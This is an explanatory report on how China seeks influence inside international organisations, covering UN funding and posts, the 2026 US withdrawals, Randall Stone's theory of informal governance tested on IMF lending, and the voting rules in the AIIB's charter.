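# China's Strategies for Influence Inside Multilateral Institutions

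## International organisations and China's place in them

China seeks influence in international organisations in three main ways. It campaigns for the top posts in United Nations agencies, takes part in the bodies that write technical standards, and founds its own organisations. The best known of these is the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB), a development bank that opened in Beijing in 2016. How much influence China can gain in each way depends on rules that differ considerably between organisations.

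### How an international organisation works

States create international organisations by treaty and become their members. Most of these organisations have a similar structure. An assembly of all the members decides the budget and the broad programme, and often chooses the executive head. A smaller governing body, such as a council or executive board, supervises the organisation between the assembly's meetings. A secretariat of salaried staff does the daily work under the executive head, whose title may be director-general, secretary-general or president. In the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO), for example, all members meet every two years in a Conference, which elects the Director-General, and 49 of them sit on a Council. Qu Dongyu of China has been Director-General since 2019.

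Political scientists often describe member states as principals, who make decisions, and the secretariat as their agent, which carries them out. In practice, the secretariat has some freedom. As Foot and Haug point out in *Towards a UN with Chinese characteristics?*, UN bodies have hired staff and run projects with considerable independence, and UN leaders have tried to steer the states that instruct them. This freedom gives governments a good reason to want their own nationals in top posts. The UN Charter forbids UN staff to seek or take instructions from any government, but many governments still try to place their nationals in useful positions.

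Members reach decisions in one of three ways:

- **One state, one vote.** In the UN General Assembly each of the 193 members has a single vote, so China counts for as much as Tuvalu.
- **Votes weighted by money.** In the International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to governments in financial trouble, the United States holds about 16.5 percent of the votes and China about 6 percent. The biggest decisions need 85 percent, so the United States can stop them alone. A holding of that size is a blocking share, in effect a veto. China has one in the AIIB.
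- **Consensus.** In the World Trade Organization (WTO) a proposal normally passes if no member present objects.

When an organisation decides by consensus, every member has a veto, and a single member can do a lot of damage with it. The United States has blocked all new judges for the WTO's appeals court since 2017 (Romero and Patrick 2026, *Retreat, Rebel, Replace, or Reform?*). The court fell below its quorum of three in December 2019 and has not functioned since. On the UN Security Council, only five of the fifteen members, including China, hold a permanent seat and a veto.

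The Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) is one of 15 specialized agencies, which belong to the wider UN system but are legally separate from the UN and have their own members, budgets and heads. Each agency collects data, gives technical help and sometimes writes rules in one field, such as health, aviation or telecommunications. A multilateral development bank lends to governments, and sometimes to firms, for projects such as roads and power stations. Its member states put up capital, the bank borrows against that capital more cheaply than most of its clients could, and a board representing the members oversees the lending. A technical standards body brings together engineers from companies and governments to agree on specifications, such as how a phone connects to a mast. Most standards are voluntary, but equipment that doesn't follow them may not work with other companies' equipment,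 and a firm that owns patents needed to meet a standard can often collect royalties from everyone who adopts it. The categories overlap a little. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), for example, is both a specialized agency and a standards body.

The UN system's money comes mainly from assessed contributions, which are compulsory dues, and voluntary contributions. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *How Much Does the U.S. Fund the United Nations?*, the formula for dues uses national income, debt and income per head; the General Assembly resets the scale every three years, and no member's share of the regular budget may exceed 22 percent. Specialized agencies collect dues separately. Voluntary contributions are either core money, which the recipient may spend on anything within its mandate, or earmarked money, which the donor ties to a purpose.

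These forms of funding give donors different degrees of influence. Baumann, Haug and Weinlich (2022), in *China's Expanding Engagement with the United Nations Development Pillar*, argue that assessed dues are designed to keep payment separate from influence, because members decide together what each owes and what the money is for. Core money gives a donor some general leverage, since the donor can stop paying. Earmarked money gives a donor direct influence over the activity it funds. It made up $41.0 billion of the $67.6 billion that UN entities received in 2023, compared with $13.8 billion in assessed dues, according to the British accountants' institute ICAEW. Earmarking did not begin with China. A few rich Western states provided much of the earmarked money, and Foot and Haug conclude that this gave them a de facto say over large parts of the UN's work.

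### China's path since 1971

The People's Republic of China was founded in 1949 but had no seat at the UN until October 1971. The government on Taiwan held China's seat until then, when the General Assembly voted to give it to Beijing, along with the permanent place on the Security Council. Beijing took up China's membership of the World Bank and the IMF in 1980 and joined the WTO in 2001.

For most of its time in the UN, China was a quiet member. It cast six vetoes in the Security Council between 1971 and 2010, and 14 between 2011 and 2024. Foot and Haug connect the change to Libya, where a UN-authorised intervention in 2011 ended with the overthrow and killing of Muammar Gaddafi. In their reading, China used its vetoes over Syria overwhelmingly to keep the same thing from happening to another government.

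The wider shift in China's activity has been dated to the early 2010s. It accelerated after Xi Jinping became leader of the Communist Party in November 2012. In 2013 China launched the Belt and Road Initiative, a programme of infrastructure projects abroad, and soon sought to involve UN agencies in it. In 2015 Xi pledged an initial $2 billion for cooperation among developing countries, and in 2016 China set up a fund inside the UN Secretariat with $200 million promised over ten years. At one point Chinese nationals headed four of the UN's 15 specialized agencies.

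China's latest broad statement of policy is the Global Governance Initiative, a set of principles that Xi proposed on 1 September 2025 at a meeting in Tianjin of the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, a Eurasian grouping (Beijing Review, 2025). The initiative creates no organisation, but China has been founding organisations too. One that mediates disputes between states opened in Hong Kong in October 2025. Fudan University's *China Steps Up Preparations for World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* (2026) traces another, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), to a proposal by Premier Li Qiang in July 2025. An agreement on WAICO was signed in Shanghai a year later.

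### What China pays

China's share of the UN regular budget rose from under 1 percent in 2000 to over 20 percent in 2025, according to the State Council Information Office's white paper *More Just and Equitable Global Governance* (2026). A formula based mostly on national income sets these shares, so much of the rise would have happened whatever Beijing wanted. China's voluntary contributions are a better indication of its commitment, and it ranks lower in those.

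| Kind of money | Year | China's rank | Share or sum | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular budget (assessed) | 2026 | 2nd | 20 percent | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Peacekeeping budget (assessed) | 2026 | 2nd | not given | China's State Council Information Office |
| All government money, assessed and voluntary | 2024 | 4th | $2.5 billion | Council on Foreign Relations |
| Voluntary core money | 2023 | 18th | about $40 million | Foot and Haug |

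Counting all government contributions to the United Nations, China ranked fifth in 2023 and fourth in 2024. Voronoi's data graphic *Who Contributes the Most to the United Nations?* (2026) ranks it third for 2025, behind the United States and Germany. China may have risen partly because other donors cut their contributions. The American total fell by about half, from over $14 billion in 2024 to $7.1 billion in 2025.

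China's core contributions have stayed at about $40 million a year since 2018, less than Ireland gave in 2023. Foot and Haug take this as a sign that Beijing is wary of UN bureaucracies with money of their own to spend. They also mention a more innocent explanation, that most developing countries give little core money and China still counts as one at the UN. But China does give voluntary money when it can direct how it is spent. Its earmarked funding for the UN human rights office rose from $100,000 in 2017 to $4 million in 2023, largely to promote the "right to development", the idea that economic development is itself a human right. The increase moved China from 42nd to 18th among the office's donors, though the sum is tiny relative to China's budget.

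China also pays its UN dues late. Payment is due by the end of January, but China's arrived on 27 December in 2024 and on 29 October in 2025. Sputnik's *聯合國秘書長辦公室：中國已繳納聯合國常規預算會費* (2026) reported that in 2026 the UN spokesman thanked Beijing for paying its share of over $641 million in full only at the start of September. The delay matters because the United States and China together owe 42 percent of the regular budget, according to GZERO Media's *The UN's "major donor syndrome"* (2026), and the United States has mostly stopped paying.

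### What the United States left in 2026

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the US government to withdraw from 66 bodies, 35 outside the UN and 31 within it. The White House justified the withdrawal in *President Donald J. Trump Withdraws the United States from International Organizations* (2026) by saying that these bodies undermine American independence and waste taxpayers' money.

The headline number overstates the change. *Withdrawing the United States from International Organizations, Conventions, and Treaties* (2026), published in the Federal Register, defines withdrawal from UN entities as ceasing to take part or to pay, as far as the law permits. The list contains no specialized agency. Eugene Chen, in The Global Observatory's *The US Memo on Withdrawing from UN Organizations* (2026), concludes that the UN climate convention is the only separate UN-system organisation the United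 States is actually leaving under the order. Nearly all the other UN entries are departments, funds and committees of the UN itself, and had received no American money since Trump took office a year earlier.

Separate US decisions had a larger effect. The United States completed its exit from the World Health Organization (WHO) on 22 January 2026, and its exit from UNESCO, the UN's education and culture agency, takes effect in December 2026. By the spring of 2026 it owed the UN about $4 billion and had paid about $160 million of that in February. But it remains in the World Bank, the IMF, the WTO, and the agencies for telecommunications, aviation and shipping. Chen argues that Washington stays in the specialized agencies because it finds membership useful for countering China. The United States therefore still belongs to most of the organisations where China competes for top posts or over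 technical standards.

US withdrawals have left some forums to China, which remains a member of most of the bodies concerned, according to the German broadcaster DW. *Opting Out*, Allison Lombardo's analysis for the Washington think tank CSIS, describes large Chinese delegations at the UN's regional economic commissions in Bangkok and Santiago, both on Trump's withdrawal list. The list also includes the UN Department of Economic and Social Affairs, which a Chinese official, Wu Hongbo, headed from 2012 to 2017.

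The clearest case is WHO, where China is set to become the largest state donor. It has pledged an extra $500 million over five years, which Romero and Patrick put at roughly forty times its previous yearly voluntary contribution. Foot and Haug had thought China unlikely to use voluntary contributions to fill gaps left by the United States, but they also expected it to spend more where it saw its interests at stake, and the WHO pledge could be an example. A single pledge to one agency is too little evidence to change the general picture of China as a careful spender.

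### Two accounts of China's aims

Beijing says the present international system rests on sound principles but works unfairly in practice. In its *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs lists three faults: developing countries have too little representation, powerful states flout the UN Charter and Security Council resolutions, and institutions are too slow to deal with problems such as climate change. The ministry wants a larger say for developing countries, rules that apply equally to all, and no interference in any country's domestic affairs. It says reform "does not mean to overturn the existing international order". The State Council Information Office repeats the point in its white paper of June 2026 and complains that "a certain major power" has been quitting organisations and cutting off their funds.

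Some outside readers accept much of this. *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026), from the London policy institute Chatham House, describes a plan that would rebalance the UN system rather than replace it and that responds to real grievances in developing countries. It questions the funding, however, because the white paper contains no major new financial commitments.

Critics see the party-state, meaning the Communist Party and the government it runs, as the main beneficiary. Foot and Haug argue that China is working towards a UN in which governments closely control the staff, the security of states comes before the rights of individuals, and the developing-country majority grows stronger with China as its leader. They interpret Beijing's calls for a "UN-centred" world as calls for a more China-centred one. They note that China preaches the equality of states while defending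 the privileges of the Security Council's permanent members. They also cite the pressure on Chinese nationals in the UN to be "patriots" who coordinate closely with Beijing. Wu himself said that Chinese international civil servants would "undoubtedly defend our country's interests" on matters of sovereignty and security, which is hard to reconcile with the Charter's rule against taking instructions from governments.

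Many governments in the developing world view China's rise more favourably. Baumann and colleagues find that these governments have concerns but hope a more balanced order will open up political and economic opportunities.

Much of what China does in international organisations is consistent with either of two aims, sincerely seeking a larger voice for poor countries or mainly seeking protection from criticism. A government with either aim would run candidates for agency posts, fund selected programmes and found a development bank. The two aims would lead to different behaviour when China's own interest conflicts with an organisation's rules or with the wishes of other developing countries, so those cases are better evidence of its motives than white papers are.

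One question is what China has gained from the posts, the standards work and the organisations it has founded. Another is whether existing theory, which scholars based mainly on the conduct of the United States, predicts how China behaves when it leads an organisation. The answer to the second question would matter a great deal if China ever led a consortium of states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

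## The theory of informal governance and the US record behind it

Many international organisations never hold a vote, or hold only unanimous ones, so their voting rules reveal little about who decides. In *Controlling Institutions* (2011), Randall Stone, a political scientist at the University of Rochester, describes in detail how they make decisions instead. He calls it informal governance, meaning unwritten rules and influence that modify or replace an organisation's written procedures. Most of his evidence comes from the IMF, where he worked in the archives, interviewed staff and directors, and analysed the loan records. In nearly all of his evidence, the leading state is the United States.

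Stone (2008), in *The Scope of IMF Conditionality*, argues that strong and weak states both join international organisations because they get different things out of a mixture of formal and informal rules. Two simpler views each fail to explain why one of these groups takes part. If the organisations are just tools of the strongest state, weaker states have no good reason to join them. If they are bureaucracies that have escaped their members' control, strong states have no good reason to keep giving them money and authority.

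### Three kinds of power

*Informal governance in international organizations* (Stone, 2013) defines formal power as the control that the written rules give a member, such as votes, vetoes and committee seats. This power determines what an organisation does in ordinary times.

Informal power is the ability to get a result inside an organisation by going outside normal channels, and using it has drawbacks. A finance minister who phones the head of the IMF to ask for gentler terms for an ally is using it. Large states are better placed to do this because they know more, can reach the right official quickly, and find officials more willing to do what they ask. Other members also tend to defer to large states when their own main interests aren't involved, since few governments want a confrontation over another country's loan.

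A state has structural power in an organisation when it has an attractive alternative to it and using that alternative would harm other members. The United States, for instance, can often get more from a trading partner in one-to-one talks than through the WTO, and every other WTO member knows it. A state gets the most from structural power by staying in the organisation, because the possibility of its leaving can win concessions for years, while leaving would lose it whatever the organisation was worth to it.

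### Why weaker members accept it

A state with a good outside option, meaning what it can get if it leaves or bypasses the organisation, has trouble making a believable promise to always obey the rules. Other states can foresee that it will walk away if a rule threatens something it cares about deeply. They will believe the same promise from a weak state that has nowhere else to go.

Stone thinks this handicap makes an exchange over time possible. In ordinary times, weaker states get a larger share of formal control than their resources would justify. In return, when the leading state has intense interests in a decision, the others let it take temporary control and reach a different outcome than the normal procedure would have. This is called an override. Governments rarely write this bargain down or discuss it. It holds as long as membership is worth more to each state than its outside option,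 a condition called the participation constraint.

*A theory of international organization* (2011), the second chapter of Stone's book, also defines legitimacy as voluntary participation. This notion is thin, because a government that stays in an organisation only because every alternative is worse counts as a willing participant, however unfair it thinks the rules are. Its advantage is that researchers can observe whether states join, stay and leave.

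Overriding a decision has to carry some penalty for the leading state, usually bad publicity, or it would override every decision it disliked. If the penalty is too light, manipulation becomes routine and membership stops being worthwhile for everyone else. If it is too heavy, the leading state loses interest in the organisation and leaves, which makes cooperation less valuable for the remaining members. Stone gives an example of each problem in the introduction to *Controlling Institutions*. The IMF followed American preferences so closely that it lost much of its standing in poor countries, and Washington sidelined the UN Security Council when the Council failed to support it over Yugoslavia and Iraq.

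Members can make overrides easier or harder through the way they delegate authority. Overrides are easy when an executive head and staff have wide discretion, because the leading state needs to persuade only a few people, in private. They are hard when members delegate to judges, because a court has to justify its rulings by legal reasoning and a party that lobbies the judges is plainly misbehaving. Decisions by assemblies of member states fall somewhere in between, because the debates are visible but a powerful member can still influence what reaches the agenda.

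Stone argues that weaker states accept executive discretion, which a leading state can easily exploit, when they expect that state's long-term aims to match their own. The IMF's main shareholders broadly agreed on careful budgets and open markets, and disagreed mostly about when to make exceptions. Trade conflicts last longer, so governments let the WTO judge disputes under existing rules but gave it little power to make new ones. The paralysis of the WTO's appeals court since 2019 fits the theory fairly well, since the United States could not easily bend the court's rulings, so it blocked the appointment of judges. But this is only one case, and there are other possible explanations.

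### A worked example

In a hypothetical organisation, one decision in ten is a crisis for the leading state, and each override reduces that state's payoff by an amount c.

| | Ordinary decision (9 in 10) | Crisis (1 in 10) | Outside the organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state | 1, or 3 − c if it overrides | 20 − c, with an override | 2 |
| Other members | 3 | −10 | 1 |

The leading state would gain 2 and lose c by overriding an ordinary decision, so it will not override one as long as c is at least 2.

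If it overrides only in crises, its average result is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (20 − c), or 2.9 − 0.1c. Outside the organisation it would get 2. It stays in if 2.9 − 0.1c is at least 2, so c can be at most 9. The cost of an override must therefore lie between 2 and 9.

Costs above 9 can deter the leading state from joining even when they would not deter it from an override. At a cost of 12, it would still gain 8 from an override once a crisis had come, so it might well go ahead. But it would average only 1.7 from membership, so a government that looked ahead would not have joined.

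The other members get 0.9 × 3 − 0.1 × 10 = 1.7 on average, which is better than the 1 they can get outside. They accept losses in the occasional crisis because they gain from ordinary decisions. If a share p of decisions are crises, their average is 3(1 − p) − 10p, or 3 − 13p. This falls below 1 when p exceeds 2/13, so they leave if crises make up more than about 15 percent of decisions. Even at the original crisis rate of 10 percent, they would leave if a rival organisation offered them more than 1.7.

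A cost below 2 can also drive the members out, because the leading state would then override ordinary decisions too. If this cut the members' result in ordinary decisions from 3 to below about 2.2, they would be better off outside, even if crises were as rare as before.

The burden of an override also deters the leading state from inventing crises. It has a strong incentive to call an ordinary disagreement a crisis, and other governments can't see how much the issue matters to it. But if an override lowers its payoff by more than 2, it loses more than it gains from a false claim.

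If the leading state's outside option improves from 2 to 2.5, the highest cost it will accept drops from 9 to 4. Once the outside option exceeds 2.7, no cost is both low enough to keep the state in and high enough to restrain it in ordinary times. This is one way to explain why Stone expects more informality where power is more skewed, because a state that hardly needs the organisation will stay only if the cost of overrides is low. He also expects more informality where the leading state's interests are more volatile, since the ordinary rules will then clash with them more often. The members' limit of 2 in 13 shows why volatility can also break up an organisation.

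### How the United States steers the IMF with 17 percent of the votes

When Stone published his 2008 study, the United States held about 17 percent of IMF votes, enough to veto the biggest decisions but not to make the IMF lend generously to an ally. Stone compares the United States to a minority shareholder who controls a company because he puts in the effort and the other owners don't. They leave control to him because their interests rarely conflict with his.

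The IMF's lending procedure helps informal influence, because whoever shapes a loan agreement before it reaches the Executive Board has in effect decided the outcome. IMF staff negotiate the agreement with the borrowing government, and the managing director then brings it to the board, which represents the members. The board cannot amend the agreement, because the borrower has already accepted the terms, and nearly always approves it unanimously.

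Most IMF directors do not go on missions to borrowing countries, unless they represent the borrower, and do not see the confidential briefs that set the limits of what a negotiator may offer. IMF officials told Stone that this secrecy protects the negotiations, since a director who knew the staff's limits might pass them on. But it also means that the United States, the only member with other ways of finding out, faces no competition from other members. The US director routinely interviewed the heads of missions to Latin America before they left and after they came back. Senior US Treasury officials were closely involved in the details of talks with Mexico, Russia, Indonesia and South Korea. Having the IMF's headquarters in Washington also helps the United States.

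The G-7, a group of seven rich democracies with no treaty or secretariat, gave the United States another way to influence the IMF. According to Stone, most of the IMF's major policy changes were announced there first, and the G-7's deputy finance ministers still held conference calls before important loans even after the larger G-20 had overtaken the group. Marc Leland, a Treasury official under President Reagan, called the IMF "a convenient conduit for U.S. influence".

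All this shows that American officials had access, but not that borrowers got different treatment as a result. Testing that requires looking at the loans.

### IMF conditions and their enforcement

Countries that borrow from the IMF promise reforms, such as cutting the deficit or selling state firms. These promises are the loan's conditions, and most borrowers want fewer of them. If the United States intervenes to help its friends, we should expect it to reduce the conditions, but only for countries that matter to it and that need the money badly enough to ask for its help.

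Stone tested these expectations on the 96 countries that had IMF programmes between 1992 and 2002. He sorted the conditions into 19 categories and counted how many the IMF was testing on each review date. In any given month, the IMF was testing the average programme on six categories. He measured a country's importance to Washington by the amount of US foreign aid it received.

Stone first examined which countries get IMF programmes. A programme exists only if a government wants one and the IMF agrees, and when there is no programme, outsiders usually can't tell which side said no. So Stone used a statistical model that estimates the two decisions separately, on 14,440 monthly observations of countries with no programme in force. Recipients of US aid were 39 percent more likely to win IMF approval. Aid from other rich countries made no detectable difference.

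The effect of US aid on the number of conditions depended on how exposed the borrower was, measured by its debt payments, short-term debt and reliance on trade. Among highly exposed countries with capable administrations, an increase of one standard deviation in US aid was associated with a reduction of about one-third in the scope of conditions. Among weak states that were not exposed, the same increase was associated with about 20 percent more conditions, though few loans fell into this group. In countries that received no US aid, exposure had no effect on conditions.

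Aid might be a proxy for something else that makes the IMF lenient, such as a borrower's size or competence, and Stone controlled for several such factors. The dependence on exposure is better evidence than the average effect, because it is hard to think of a hidden factor that would soften aid recipients' terms only when they were in trouble. But IMF staff could have worried about a crisis in a country like Egypt and softened its terms without US pressure.

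In the same data, the governments most eager for IMF loans got somewhat fewer conditions than the reluctant ones. This is evidence against the idea of the IMF as a runaway bureaucracy, because an agency trying to expand its influence should impose the most conditions on the most desperate borrowers.

Enforcement shows a similar pattern. *The Political Economy of IMF Lending in Africa* (Stone 2004) followed 53 African countries month by month from 1990 to 2000 and measured how long the IMF kept loans suspended after countries broke their promises. Suspension is mostly automatic when a country misses a target. Resuming the loan requires a decision by the Executive Board, which may soften the terms, so the length of a suspension can reveal political influence. If enforcement was weak because staff were lazy, the IMF should have been strictest with the countries its big shareholders were watching,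 but if the shareholders were interfering, it should have been most lenient with those countries.

The IMF was most lenient toward the African countries that received the most US aid. Stone estimates that the average suspension lasted less than six months for a country at the top of the aid scale and almost 24 months for one at the bottom. The margin of error is wide, but a cautious reading puts the difference at 4.7 months or more. A country's central bank reserves, among the IMF's most common formal targets, helped predict when a suspension would begin but not how long it would last.

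The African study also found shorter suspensions for countries with ties to France or Britain. Members of the CFA zone, a group of mostly former French colonies whose currency France guarantees, had suspensions almost 17 months shorter than those of other countries. Membership of the Commonwealth, which Britain promotes, cut suspensions by about a year, although that estimate is compatible with anything from two weeks to two years. France and Britain had no formal right to protect these countries. Elsewhere, according to Stone's interviews at the IMF, the United States kept other large shareholders from interfering, including Japan over Indonesia and South Korea in the Asian financial crisis. A leading state's informal privileges may therefore have exceptions in regions where another large power holds the stronger position.

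Favoured countries expected lenient treatment, so they broke their agreements more often and had their programmes suspended more often, though for shorter periods. Stone thinks this is one reason IMF programmes in Africa achieved so little.

Other researchers had reached broadly compatible results. In *The International Monetary Fund*, Steinwand and Stone (2007) reviewed the quantitative studies of the IMF and found substantial evidence of outside influence at every stage, from a country's entry into a programme to the enforcement of its conditions.

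### The World Bank and the Security Council

Several studies find that the World Bank, too, has favoured friends of the United States. *In-Group Punishment in International Relations* (Qian, Vreeland and Zhao, 2024) points out that almost every project that reaches the board wins approval, with or without American support. Any favours must therefore come earlier, when staff are choosing and designing projects.

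Qian and colleagues examined why the United States votes against projects that will pass anyway. They compared its votes on projects in countries that had helped to found the AIIB against Washington's wishes with its votes on projects elsewhere, controlling for fixed differences between countries and years. The United States became less likely to support projects in founding countries whose votes in the UN General Assembly were close to its own. It did not treat founders with more distant positions differently, or friendly countries that joined after it had dropped its opposition. The effect was weaker for infrastructure projects, for which founders could turn to the AIIB. Qian and colleagues interpret the votes as a way to show displeasure with friendly countries that had defied the United States.

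In terms of Stone's theory, those friends were helping to build an alternative to a US-led organisation. A leading state has reason to discourage alternatives because they make it harder to keep members. The formal US votes in this case did not harm the borrowers, which suggests that Washington wanted to send a message without driving its friends further away.

Some of the World Bank's informal favours went to poor countries. Stone cites Kevin Morrison's study of grants from the bank's fund for the poorest countries, which found that countries on the Executive Board got more than their share in the 1980s. This was presumably because their directors had better information and easier access to senior staff. The advantage disappeared after the bank tied grants to staff ratings of each country's performance, so a formal rule can weaken informal influence. But this rule came from informal pressure,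 since the United States and other big donors had linked their next contributions to the reform.

Other studies examine countries that hold one of the ten elected seats on the UN Security Council. Because terms last two years, researchers can compare the same country on and off the Council, which makes it less likely that they are only measuring the effect of long-standing friendly relations. *Do We Really Know What We Think We Know About the Politics of IMF Lending?* (Copelovitch and Powers 2021) describes the consensus that countries receive more IMF and World Bank loans, on better terms, while they sit on the Council. Scholars disagree about whether anyone explicitly buys votes. The pattern also does not show who the buyer would be, because large shareholders other than the United States care about Council votes too.

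### How firm the American evidence is

Copelovitch and Powers challenge the broader claim that the United States gets better IMF treatment for its friends, but not the Council studies. They argue that this result depends heavily on identifying friends by how similarly they vote to the United States in the UN General Assembly. From 1981 to 2017, the raw correlation between a country's political distance from Washington, measured by those votes, and the size of its IMF loans is only −0.07, where zero would mean no relationship. The correlation between political distance and the conditions attached to loans is −0.03.

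They then measured political closeness by the treaties two countries had both signed and the organisations they both belonged to. By this measure, American influence looked much weaker, and in some tests closeness to the United States was associated with a lower chance of an IMF programme. Closeness to the five largest shareholders taken together often explained lending just as well as closeness to the United States alone did.

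The near-zero correlations are less damaging to Stone's theory than they appear. He argues that the United States intervenes rarely and only for important countries in trouble, and such an effect could easily disappear in an average across all borrowers. His main results also come from foreign aid, not UN votes. Voting with the United States had no detectable effect on conditions in his 2008 study, nor on the length of suspensions in Africa. The finding about the five largest shareholders is more serious, because it means that loans may follow the shared wishes of a group and that scholars may have wrongly credited Washington alone. Stone's result that only American aid helped countries win approval is evidence against this. Aid and shared treaties measure different things, so neither side has refuted the other.

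Copelovitch and Powers also disagree with Stone about outside options. Stone argues that the United States has leverage in the IMF because it can act alone. They think this ability limits American influence there, because other members ask why the United States hasn't used its own money first. Both effects could occur, in different crises.

American influence does not always soften the terms of IMF loans, and its effect depends on who in the United States is lobbying. Stone's 2008 model assumed that American companies had little reason to lobby over the details of a loan, because the IMF's usual policies suited them. Park and Stone later found that narrow lobbying by banks increases the kinds of conditions that banks favour, while broad lobbying during a crisis in a prominent emerging market pushes the IMF to lend and weakens its bargaining position.

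This evidence makes it likely that the United States has swayed IMF decisions in favour of preferred countries during crises. It is weaker on how often this happened and how much was due to the United States alone. All of it is observational, and most of the detailed work concerns the IMF in the 1990s.

### Rival explanations

Mareike Kleine argues that informal governance can benefit all members of an institution, not just the strong. Stone presents her work on the European Union alongside his own. She finds that EU governments often ignore the voting procedure in their treaties to spare one another trouble at home. If a law would badly hurt one government politically, the others give way and expect the same consideration later. Kleine found no sign that richer or larger states got more of this consideration.

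This arrangement has the same weakness as Stone's, in that any government can pretend to be in trouble. In Stone's model, the drawbacks of an override discourage such claims. In Kleine's account, the government holding the EU Council's rotating presidency judges whether a complaint is sincere. The others trust its judgement if it has no stake in the matter. If it does have a stake, it leaves the question to the next presidency.

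Stone replies that Kleine studied routine laws with fairly low stakes, and that German power was obvious when the eurozone had to decide on bailouts. This is reasonable, but it narrows his theory to the claim that power explains informality when stakes are high. Mutual convenience may explain much of the rest. Cases where a small state has an intense interest can help distinguish the two accounts. Kleine would expect other states to accommodate it, while Stone would expect them to do so much less often than for a large state.

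Jeffrey Chwieroth puts more weight on the staff. He found that the IMF gave larger loans to countries whose top economic officials had trained in British or American economics departments, as many of its own staff had. The effect grew as economists came to dominate the staff. Chwieroth attributes it partly to shared beliefs and partly to career incentives, because staff want to promote loans that are likely to succeed and they trust people who think as they do.

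Staff influence and state influence can coexist, and Chwieroth also found that countries with close ties to the United States received larger loans. His data cannot show whether both kinds of influence affected loans to the same countries. Staff habits may decide most cases, with the United States stepping in only for the few it cares about. But if the staff account is right, a government that wants influence would do better to change who works in the secretariat, and what they believe, than to telephone the executive head in a crisis. The results would come slowly but would last beyond any single dispute.

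### Predictions to test on China

Chinese behaviour is a fairly independent test of Stone's theory because he did not design it around China. Each prediction below follows from his argument and is listed with the evidence that would count against it.

1. **Skewed power and volatile interests bring more informality.** China should rely on informal influence most where it is much stronger than the other members and where its interests change suddenly. It should have less room for it where several members are strong. Equal use of informal influence in both settings would count against the theory.

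2. **Overrides are rare and follow intense interests.** China should leave ordinary business to the normal procedure and intervene when it sees something vital at stake. Constant meddling in small matters would be bad for the theory, and so would obedience to rules that seriously hurt Chinese interests. If small states got the same deference on matters vital to them, that would support Kleine instead.

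3. **Influence goes through officials with discretion.** Executive heads, secretariats and the people who set agendas should be more useful to China than courts or open votes. If having a Chinese national in charge makes no difference even where the post carries wide discretion, the prediction fails. If China gains more from a gradual change in the staff than from pressure in particular disputes, Chwieroth's account fits better.

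4. **A leading state gives up formal control in exchange for overrides.** In organisations it leads, China should hold less formal power than its money and economic weight could command. A veto alone doesn't settle the matter, since China has one in the AIIB and the United States has one in the IMF. A China that kept most formal control for itself and still overrode decisions often would break the bargain that Stone describes.

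5. **Too many overrides drive members away.** As overrides become more frequent, governments with good alternatives should be the first to leave, hold back money or demand stricter rules. If they stayed without complaint through frequent and costly overrides, something other than Stone's bargain would have to be keeping them in.

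## What the charters of organisations founded by China give it

A charter is the treaty that creates an organisation and sets its rules. It is the best evidence of formal power, because anyone can look up who votes, what majority a decision needs and who hires the staff. Charters don't record informal influence, such as a call to the president's office, so they can't show whether China overrides decisions. They are direct evidence on Stone's prediction that a leading state will hold less formal control than its money could secure, and they show which officials have discretion that a leading state might later use. China had a leading part in founding the AIIB, the New Development Bank and WAICO, whose charters differ considerably.

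### How the AIIB's votes add up

The Foreign and Commonwealth Office's *Articles of Agreement of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank* (2015) reproduces the AIIB's charter. Under the charter, every member appoints one governor to a Board of Governors, which meets yearly and holds all the bank's powers. The governors elect a 12-member Board of Directors, which oversees lending. Nine directors represent the Asian and Pacific ("regional") members, and three represent the other members. A president runs the staff.

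Members have three kinds of votes. Each $100,000 share carries one vote, and each founding member has 600 extra votes. All members also split equally a pool of basic votes, which makes up 12 percent of the total. The share and founding votes make up the other 88 percent, so the total is their sum divided by 0.88.

The charter's share schedule allotted 297,804 shares to China out of 981,514. With 57 founders, the votes came out as follows.

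| Kind of vote | All members | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share votes | 981,514 | 297,804 |
| Founding member votes | 34,200 | 600 |
| Basic votes | 138,506 | 2,430 |
| Total | 1,154,220 | 300,834 |

China has 26.06 percent of the votes, Global Trade Review reported when the founders signed the charter in June 2015. China was providing 30.34 percent of the capital, so the formula reduced its share by a little over four percentage points. Small states gained the most. The Maldives, with 72 shares, got about 3,100 votes, making its share of the votes nearly 40 times its share of the capital.

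In *Governance of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank in Comparative Context* (2018), Natalie Lichtenstein, the bank's first general counsel, finds that the AIIB ties votes to shareholding less closely than many older development banks do.

China's voting share has since risen slightly, to about 26.5 percent.

### What China can block, and what it can't

The AIIB's biggest decisions need what the charter calls a Super Majority. This means two-thirds of the governors, who must also represent at least three-quarters of the total voting power. If China votes no, the other members can muster at most 73.5 percent, so the proposal fails even if every one of them supports it. The governors need a Super Majority to:

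- raise the bank's authorised capital, or let an existing member buy more shares;
- let the regional members' holding fall below 75 percent of the capital;
- elect, suspend or remove the president;
- change the size or make-up of the Board of Directors;
- raise the ceiling on lending;
- finance recipients outside the usual categories;
- suspend a member or amend the charter.

The Board of Directors also needs three-quarters of the voting power to adopt major operational and financial policies, or to delegate authority to the president.

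China's veto does not cover ordinary loans, although Global Trade Review described it as extending to the bank's investment decisions. The directors approve investments by a simple majority of the votes cast, unless they have delegated the decision to the president, so China can lose such a vote. It still has a large advantage, because if everyone votes, it needs only about a third of the other members' votes to win.

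China can't keep new members out of the AIIB by itself either. Admission takes a majority of the governors holding a majority of the votes, which is easier to reach than the three-quarters of voting power that the Asian Development Bank requires. The one exception is for applicants that are "not sovereign". Under Article 3, the member responsible for such an applicant's international relations must present or agree to its application. Beijing regards Taiwan as part of China, so on its reading Taiwan can apply only with the Chinese government's consent. Taiwan belongs to the Asian Development Bank but refused to join the AIIB on those terms.

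Other members can also block a Super Majority. More than a third of the governors can do so however few shares they hold, but blocking by votes is much harder for anyone except China. At the founding, the next five shareholders (India, Russia, Germany, South Korea and Australia) together held about 24.5 percent of the votes, just short of a blocking share. If the founders had set the threshold at 85 percent, as in the IMF, India, Russia and Germany could have blocked decisions together. The lower threshold leaves China as the only member with a veto of its own, and middle-sized members need more partners to block a decision.

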